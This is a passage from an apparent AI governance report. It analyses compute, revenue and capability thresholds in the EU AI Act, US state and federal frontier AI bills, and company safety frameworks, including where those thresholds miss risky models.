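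The most familiar problem with the threshold is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Two years later, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would need about 10^24 at the low end of that range and less than 3 × 10^21 at the high end, which is well below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The range is too wide to say with much confidence how far the capability achievable at the threshold has already risen.

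In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI argued that it would probably not be enough for the Commission to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, because developers are also changing what they spend compute on. When lawmakers were drafting the Act, 90% to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers have since put much more compute into reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems in steps.

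Epoch AI compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with o1, which it believed to be the same model after reasoning training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems, though part of the gain came from o1 using more compute to answer. OpenAI had not published the compute figures, but Epoch AI estimated that the additional training took less than 10% of the compute used for pre-training. The data are firmer for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reasoning training raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

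The Act counts the compute used for reasoning training but gives each operation the same weight as any other. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 10% for reasoning, the total is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model could improve as much as o1 did and still be below the threshold. Epoch AI also reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast can't last long because there aren't enough chips, but it could make reasoning training the larger part of the total.

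A model can also learn from a stronger model, which developers call distillation. In an early example, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Under the Act's accounting rules, a company counts the compute a teacher uses to generate training data, but doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a teacher the size of Llama 3 405B generates one trillion of those tokens. Generating them takes only the forward step, so it adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about a third of the threshold, although training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

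Finally, models can gain capability after training. Many do better if they can spend more computation on each answer, search the web or run code. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a developer might match the capability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by using only 10^24 FLOP for training and heavy computation at the time of use. These figures are illustrative. Outside companies can also improve a finished model by adding tools, which doesn't change its training compute.

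### What changes risk at the same capability

How people can access a model may be the most important piece of context the compute threshold leaves out. A company that offers its model only over the internet can filter requests and block suspicious users. If it publishes the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and Ansari notes that further training can remove its built-in safeguards. The Act's systemic-risk duties cover openly published models, but the Act doesn't set a lower compute threshold for them.

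The number of users affects other kinds of harm. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, gives the example of bias, which becomes a systemic problem when very many people rely on the same model, even if the model isn't especially advanced.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, does count users. It places stricter duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that in August 2026 the Commission applied these duties to ChatGPT, whose search function had about 159 million. A count of users could be a useful addition to the compute threshold but would be a poor replacement for it, because a model that three people use to design a weapon would fall far below 45 million users.

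Society's defences also matter. Erben and colleagues point out that a capability may become less dangerous as people adapt, or as other AI models help defend against it. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is less of a threat once defenders have used a similar model to find and fix them. Access, safeguards and users differ between models, so they could be part of a conditional threshold. But defences change for all models at about the same time, as immunity did during the pandemic, which is a reason for changing the threshold for every model.

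### The case for compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued early on against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's summary, she called them shortsighted because they ignore the computation a model uses when it runs and assume a stable link between training compute and capability. The growth of reasoning models since then has confirmed much of her criticism.

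Other critics want regulators to look at context instead of compute. Software that rejects job applicants unfairly can do serious harm even if it took very little compute to train. That is a good reason to regulate hiring software, but it doesn't help a regulator decide what to do about a general-purpose model. The developer can't list in advance everything people will do with the model, and some precautions, such as protecting it from theft, have to be in place before anybody uses it.

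Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that critics had misunderstood the threshold's purpose. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they want to use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use tests of each model to decide which safeguards it needs. A first filter has to be easy to measure and available early. Companies can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. Capability tests require a finished model, and nobody can count users until after release.

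They also argued that the threshold is hard to evade, because a company that cuts its training compute generally ends up with a weaker model. Distillation weakens this argument because it lets a company keep much of a large model's ability in a small one. They advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later training usually took about 1% of the compute and 14% at most. DeepSeek's R1 exceeded that within a few months, so the Act's broader definition has turned out to be the better choice.

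The main argument for the threshold, that compute works as a first filter, holds up better. Even Epoch AI, after listing what compute doesn't measure, expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where companies use the most compute. A filter can be wrong about many individual models and still be useful if it catches nearly all of the most dangerous ones and examining the flagged models more closely is practical.

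Heim and Koessler thought the Act mostly used compute in this way. That seems fair for the duty to reduce risks, because what it requires depends on the company's own assessment. But 10^25 FLOP is an ordinary trigger threshold for the duties to evaluate the model, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, which apply to every model above that level unless the Commission grants an exception.

### How far rebuttal and designation restore context

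The AI Act has one procedure for models that the compute threshold wrongly includes and another for models it wrongly leaves out. The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes both.

A company whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. Under the guidelines, it can use actual or forecast benchmark scores to show that the model is not among the most advanced. It should also describe anything else that affects capability, such as data quality, training methods and the tools the model is likely to use. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties stop, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

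A company can't avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with strong capabilities and good safeguards still poses a systemic risk that somebody has to keep assessing. This makes sense because the duties exist partly to check whether safeguards work, and an exemption based on safeguards would end those checks. The company can still use its safeguards to meet its duty to reduce risks.

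To catch risky models that the threshold misses, the Commission can designate a model of any size as having systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had held its first meeting by July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

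Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for designation. The first three, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute or an equivalent such as cost or energy. The other four, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, are the types of input and output, benchmark results (including the model's autonomy and the tools it can access), the model's reach in the European market, and its number of registered end-users. The Act presumes high reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, but the Commission must still consider the other criteria before deciding whether to designate it.

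| Factor | Counts towards the 10^25 line | Can support a rebuttal | Can support a designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality and algorithms | No | Yes | Yes, directly or through benchmarks |
| Learning from a larger model | Only the teacher's output, not its training | Yes | Yes, through benchmarks |
| Reasoning training | Yes, at the same weight as other training | Yes | Yes, through benchmarks |
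| Tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of users | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Safeguards | No | No | Not listed |
| Society's defences | No | Not mentioned | Not listed |

The two procedures can therefore correct most errors about capability, but they take much less account of other context. A model below the threshold can become subject to the duties because it is widely used, but there is no clear way to exempt a model above the threshold on the ground that few people use it. Neither procedure refers specifically to whether a company has published its model's parameters. Publication may affect the risk more than the number of registered users does, since people who download a model and run it themselves may not register with anyone.

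Designation is still a notable improvement on most of the thresholds in this report. Schauer's restaurant example showed how awkward it is for officials to extend a rule to cases outside its text, and OSHA can't simply add one dangerous process to its chemical list. The AI Act explicitly allows the Commission to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. But the duties begin only when the Commission informs the company that it has designated the model. By then people may already be using it, and if its parameters are public, nobody can recall the copies.

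It is unclear whether the Commission has accepted any rebuttal or designated any model. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. If the list is complete, the Commission must have added any listed model below 10^25 FLOP on grounds other than the compute threshold, and it probably accepted a rebuttal for any model well above the threshold that is missing. Outsiders could then check both groups against benchmark results and estimate how often the threshold is wrong.

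### The Act's rules based on use

The Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems depend much more on context. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and controlling critical infrastructure. Training compute does not affect the classification, so a tiny model can be high-risk if it ranks job applicants, and a huge model that recommends films generally is not.

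Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. If a company splits one decision among several linked systems, the Commission will treat them as a single system so that the company can't avoid the rules. A high-risk system keeps that status even if a person supervises it, because supervision is one of the duties. The Commission reasons the same way about safeguards on general-purpose models.

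These rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the rules for the listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission's power to enforce the compute-based duties therefore began on schedule, while the rules based on context will start late.

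According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, the stated reasons were that member states had been late in appointing enforcement authorities and that companies still lacked technical standards, guidelines and support tools. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the change would make it easier to innovate "without lowering the bar on safety", according to ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time.

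The delay to the high-risk rules is some evidence for the old argument that simple thresholds are easier to administer. The rules for hiring software, exam scoring and loan decisions need standards that fit very different products, and authorities in 27 countries to enforce them. The compute threshold needs one number and one regulator, the Commission. However, the high-risk rules also apply to far more companies, many of them small, and there was strong political pressure to cut costs for business. A single-number rule that covered as many companies might also have been delayed. The missing standards also mostly concern how companies should comply rather than which systems the rules cover, and it is usually easy to tell that a CV-sorting tool is used for hiring.

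### Whether to move the line

Under Article 51, the Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the version of the law in force from 27 July 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

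The industry's code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the duties. The experts who drafted its safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. The number of companies probably matters more than the number of models, because a company can use some of the same procedures for everything it releases. But the Commission sent its first round of questions to at least twice as many companies as the drafters had planned for, although some of them may not have a model above the threshold.

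Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure that several American state laws use, and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Their recommendations do not represent the Commission's views.

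They also list reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it. More efficient algorithms favour lowering it, because smaller training runs now produce the same capabilities. Society's growing defences and the regulator's limited staff favour raising it. England's building regulator faced the same staffing problem when it considered an 11-metre threshold.

This reflects a choice between tracking the leading models and tracking a fixed level of capability, which soon require very different thresholds. The compute behind leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so a threshold that tracks them has to rise at the same rate. A threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability has to fall at least threefold a year, on the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress. If both start at 10^25 FLOP, after two years the first is at 1.6 × 10^26 and the second is at 1.1 × 10^24, nearly 150 times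 lower.

The Act's wording fits the first aim better, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and under the guidelines that level can change. Yet a model that could help someone make a biological weapon becomes safer only if defences improve, not when a better model comes out. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would let the Commission concentrate its staff on the most capable models, where new dangers are most likely to appear first. It would also leave more of the older dangers to designation, which works one model at a time and depends on someone noticing the model.

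The Joint Research Centre's other studies look for measures that could support these decisions. It announced six studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues, on 14 October 2025 (Joint Research Centre, 2025). One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines scores from many benchmarks into a few underlying measures of capability, which could show whether a model is among the most advanced regardless of its compute. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a trigger based on both safety and capability tests, but describes the existing safety tests as still in development. The study on reach proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model.

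The Act leaves room for such additions. According to one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, thresholds could take into account how a company will release a model or how many users it may affect. The Commission could, for example, keep 10^26 FLOP for models that companies offer only through their own servers and set a lower, conditional threshold for models whose parameters they publish. Companies usually know before training how they intend to release a model, but they could change their minds later, so the lower threshold would have to apply from the moment they decided to publish.

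## American frontier AI laws: compute combined with company size

The European Union's compute threshold applies no matter who trained the model. Three American states combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's revenue, so two companies can have very different duties for equally powerful models. The state laws followed a California bill, SB 1047, that failed partly because of its threshold.

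SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic misuse of any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

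The complaint about basic functions is weak against a law on catastrophic misuse, because a model that mostly helps with recipes and homework can also help someone attack a power grid. The complaint about smaller models is stronger, and has grown stronger still as better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given capability. But it is a reason to cover more models or find a better test. Newsom wanted rules based on a system's actual risks but did not explain how a developer could know in advance whether the rules applied.

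### The California report on thresholds

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report describes four kinds of threshold and gives an example of each from existing law.

| Based on | Possible AI threshold | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury records |
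| The cost of development | Training compute | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry, need a permit |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

They recommend choosing the kind that fits the law's purpose and then considering three practical questions. One is how early the quantity can be known, which favours compute over capability tests and user counts. If a developer doesn't learn that the law applies until the model is on sale, it is too late to require careful handling of training data.

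Thresholds also differ in how well people can measure the quantity and whether outsiders can check the result. Methods for measuring compute are fairly authoritative, but experts agree much less on how to test for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can sometimes repeat a capability test, while checking compute may require monitoring the developer's computing facilities. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which can lead to widespread non-compliance.

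On this basis, the group advises against using compute alone. If lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as a first filter. Tests of risk and measures of impact fit the purpose of a safety law better but aren't ready. The group received more than 60 comments on its draft. Commenters who addressed compute disagreed about its usefulness, but all accepted that it had significant flaws.

The group also cautions against using ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a very influential model, and even Anthropic and OpenAI are small by headcount. A size threshold could miss such companies and cover a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

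Revenue does well on all three practical questions, because a company knows its previous year's revenue before it trains a model and auditors can check the figure. The questions do not cover how closely a quantity tracks danger, which Arnold and Bernardo had asked the group to add to its list, along with how hard a threshold is to evade.

### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law, as archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar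 year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering, among other things, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who warn of dangers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

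Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. They have to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two tests. The table draws on the text of both laws (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) and on two law firms' guides, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

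| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident (all frontier developers) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Duties of large developers | Safety framework, risk summaries | The same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | The same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
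| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, a developer must report within 24 hours any incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law, which is easier to judge than whether its models are safe.

The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A smaller company must still publish its short report and disclose incidents, but the state can't fine it for failing to do so. Its employees can sue in California if it retaliates against them for speaking up.

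According to JD Supra, the version of New York's law signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. It also covered smaller models that learned from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million. This made the law more consistent with California's, but the final text doesn't mention models that learn from larger ones, so it lacks a provision that was aimed at one of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds.

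Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not take deployment setting into account, but its requirements make Newsom's decision to sign it easier to understand. In the simple model, the right threshold depends on the cost of the safeguard as well as the risk, and a false alarm does little damage if the safeguard costs little. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and its maximum penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it.

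### What the revenue test adds

A developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds, so adding the revenue test can only reduce the number of companies with the full duties. It can exempt companies that the compute threshold covers unnecessarily, but it can't add any that the compute threshold misses. It also removes one of the drawbacks that the California report found in size thresholds, because a supermarket chain with huge revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. But it makes the other drawback worse by exempting small developers of powerful models from the full duties.

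The usual reason for a revenue test is ability to pay. If the full duties cost $3 million a year, they would take 0.6% of revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold and 15% from one that earns $20 million. However, any company above the compute threshold has already funded expensive training. At the same rental prices that put the EU's threshold at about $11 million, 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million, so the $3 million would add less than 3% to the cost of one training run.

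The argument for combining compute with a revenue test will become stronger as more models exceed 10^26 FLOP. Mondaq reported in July 2026 that only a handful had done so, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be far behind the leading models, and the revenue test will exempt their smaller developers without a change in the law.

Revenue may also indicate how many people use a model, since a company that earns billions from AI probably has many customers. But it is a poor measure of use when a company publishes its model's parameters, because millions of people can then download the model without paying the developer. Developers also have the least control over how these models are used.

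The revenue figure can also be up to a year out of date. A company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 counts as large only from January 2028.

California's law places few duties on the developers of some potentially dangerous models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that this may require more legislation. None of the three laws lets officials designate a risky model below the threshold, as the EU can, or lets a large developer apply for an exemption on the ground that its model is safe.

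### Two invented developers

Suppose a company with 60 employees and $80 million in yearly revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes its parameters. Five million people download it. A second company, with $40 billion in yearly revenue, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It offers the model only to 200 laboratories whose staff it has vetted, keeps the parameters on its own servers and monitors every request.

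| | Small company, public model | Large company, restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Short report on release | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | No | Yes |
| State fines for breaking the main duties | No | Yes |

If the models have similar abilities, the small company's model is probably more dangerous because its parameters are public. Yet the small company doesn't have to tell anyone whether it checked for catastrophic risks before publishing. If it had used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have had none of the duties in the table.

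The large company is not necessarily a false alarm, because thieves could steal its model, staff could misuse it, and the model could cause harm while the company was using it internally. The framework has to cover internal use and security against theft, so some of these duties make sense even for a model with no outside users. The result looks wrong mainly because the small company has so few duties.

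Access and safeguards affect what happens after a company meets both tests. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does in response. Smaller developers don't have to provide this explanation. For large developers, the two tests therefore work partly as a first filter, and each company's own framework determines most of the safeguards.

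### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They proposed making the company the main subject of regulation, with duties that begin once it spends a certain amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year.

Much of the risk comes from how a company runs itself. Weak security, careless use of unreleased models and pressure on staff to keep quiet can affect every model it builds. A company-wide rule also needs less revision when developers change how they train models. A developer could avoid a compute threshold by keeping each model just below 10^26 FLOP, but dividing $1 billion of spending among ten models would not reduce the company's total.

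A company-size threshold could miss a small company that builds a model close to the frontier, and DeepSeek may be an example. Arnold and Bernardo argue that the special problems of advanced models come from the models, "not their creators". They prefer thresholds that combine compute with other measures to thresholds based on the developer. A spending threshold could also cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion on software for self-driving cars, which has little to do with designing weapons.

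Combining a spending threshold with a compute threshold solves the carmaker problem but not the DeepSeek one. A law could instead assign each duty to the test that fits it. Whistleblower protection and security concern the whole company. Risk assessments concern a particular model, so they could apply to anyone who trains one above the compute threshold. The state laws already match duties to tests to some extent, but they make risk assessment depend on revenue.

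### The precedent of bank-size thresholds

Banking law has used thresholds based on company size for longer than AI law has. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, but allowed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Bommasani and colleagues cite the $250 billion threshold as an example of one that directs attention to the companies that need it most.

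Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

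The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, put part of the blame on the looser rules. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short of this requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. It would then have had to fix the shortfall or explain it to supervisors before the run began.

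Others denied that the higher threshold was to blame. Barney Frank, who had co-written the original law, said that raising it made no difference, but he was hardly neutral, since he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The same Federal Reserve review contains better evidence for his side. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, but had been slow to make it act on them. The stress tests of the time would not have helped much either, because they were mostly based on a recession with low interest rates.

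The higher threshold probably contributed, since the old liquidity rule would have exposed a shortage. But a lower threshold would have given more powers to supervisors who were not fully using the ones they had.

The threshold depended on other conditions as well as size. Under rules from 2019, a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets faced stricter requirements if, for example, it relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. But the conditions did not include the share of uninsured deposits, so they missed what made Silicon Valley Bank so vulnerable.

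The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but its first stress test under the stricter rules was not due until 2024. AI companies can grow much faster than banks, so California's use of the previous year's revenue could cause a similar delay.

Company size is a more natural measure for banks than for AI developers, because a larger bank generally does more damage to other businesses when it fails. The damage from a published AI model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

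### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a broad federal AI law in June 2026. Its main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July they introduced the draft's safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a different test.

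The new bill keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold but divides developers by both revenue and AI spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test over the previous 36 months, including affiliates | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None besides the compute threshold | Reports on new models and on safety incidents |
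| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, registration, yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The spending test would cover a company that has raised billions from investors but has few customers yet. The state laws treat such a company as small. The revenue requirement is low, at an average of about $17 million a year, but a laboratory that spends $3 billion and sells nothing would still be exempt from the middle tier. Officials would apply the tests at the start of every month, so a fast-growing company would move up sooner than under California's calendar-year test.

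The small company in the invented example would probably still be in the lowest tier, because it could train its model for far less than $1 billion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does take some account of access, because publishing an existing model's parameters can count as a substantial modification if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report, but its tier would stay the same.

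For very large developers, the outside body would judge whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Unlike a threshold, this standard could take account of users, safeguards and other relevant factors. The Commerce Department could also restrict any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer. An emergency order could stop a small company from publishing a model's parameters, but it would come too late if people had already downloaded them.

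A more serious flaw is how the bill updates the thresholds. A new Commerce Department official would review them at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms, but could only raise them. As in the EU, better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The restriction may be meant to reassure companies. Arnold and Bernardo note that legislators often worry about agencies extending a law too far, and suggest writing the law's purpose into the provision that lets officials update it. This would limit officials without ruling out a lower threshold.

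California has left its legislature to decide whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of both types of developer. The state's Department of Technology must make a recommendation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider how early, how simply and how verifiably a company can tell whether it is covered. These criteria closely follow the California report's three questions and do not include how well the tests track danger.

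Anthropic had also been circulating a bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic admitted that the wording of the part that would override some state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

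The Trump administration has set no compute threshold for its own voluntary programme. Mondaq reports that an executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as frontier. The director can therefore consider any relevant factor, but developers can't tell in advance whether their models will qualify.

The FRONTIER Act had not passed by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July version would have replaced the main parts of the three state laws, while the new one would override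 only less strict state laws.

Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January and have to be reintroduced. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of those rules uncertain. The New York law and the first parts of the Illinois law will take effect on 1 January.

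## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The safety frameworks that American states require from large developers began as voluntary company policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes such documents as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do rather than on how much compute went into it or how much its developer earns.

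To set a capability threshold, a company names a harm, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity, and works out which ability would let a model cause that harm or help someone else cause it. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, or the company can't rule it out, the company applies safeguards it chose beforehand, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use the model and stronger protection against theft.

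OpenAI calls its highest threshold for hacking "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

A capability threshold avoids the main fault of a compute threshold, because a good test measures the gains from reasoning training, distillation, better data and extra tools. However, it gives a later warning, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it.

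A capability threshold alone leaves out who has access to the model, which safeguards are on, how well defended the likely targets are and what other tools attackers already have.

### How four companies word their thresholds

Companies have included some of this context in their frameworks. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

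| Company and date of version | What puts a model over the threshold | Context that counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. "Critical": it could open new ones | In biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools of 2021. Safeguards count towards the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It helps attackers enough to add severe harm | Only harm beyond what would be expected without the model |
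| Meta, 2025 | "High": it helps significantly with a catastrophe on Meta's list. "Critical": it would uniquely make one possible | Other tools, and for "Critical" also whether Meta can reduce the risk in the planned use |
| Anthropic, 2026 | For example, it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Threats and safeguards, which Anthropic assesses in regular risk reports |

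OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High capability level. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. OpenAI then judges how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment", taking its safeguards into account. The capability threshold is therefore partly a first filter, and the release decision depends on context.

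Meta's definition of Critical takes account of other tools in a riskier way, because it covers only models that "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Read literally, it excludes a model if a rival's model with the same ability already makes that catastrophe possible. Every company except the first could then treat its model as below Critical.

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed safeguards. Its original policy required a set of protections at each level of capability, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the change broke promises people had relied on and described flexibility as the new version's basic principle.

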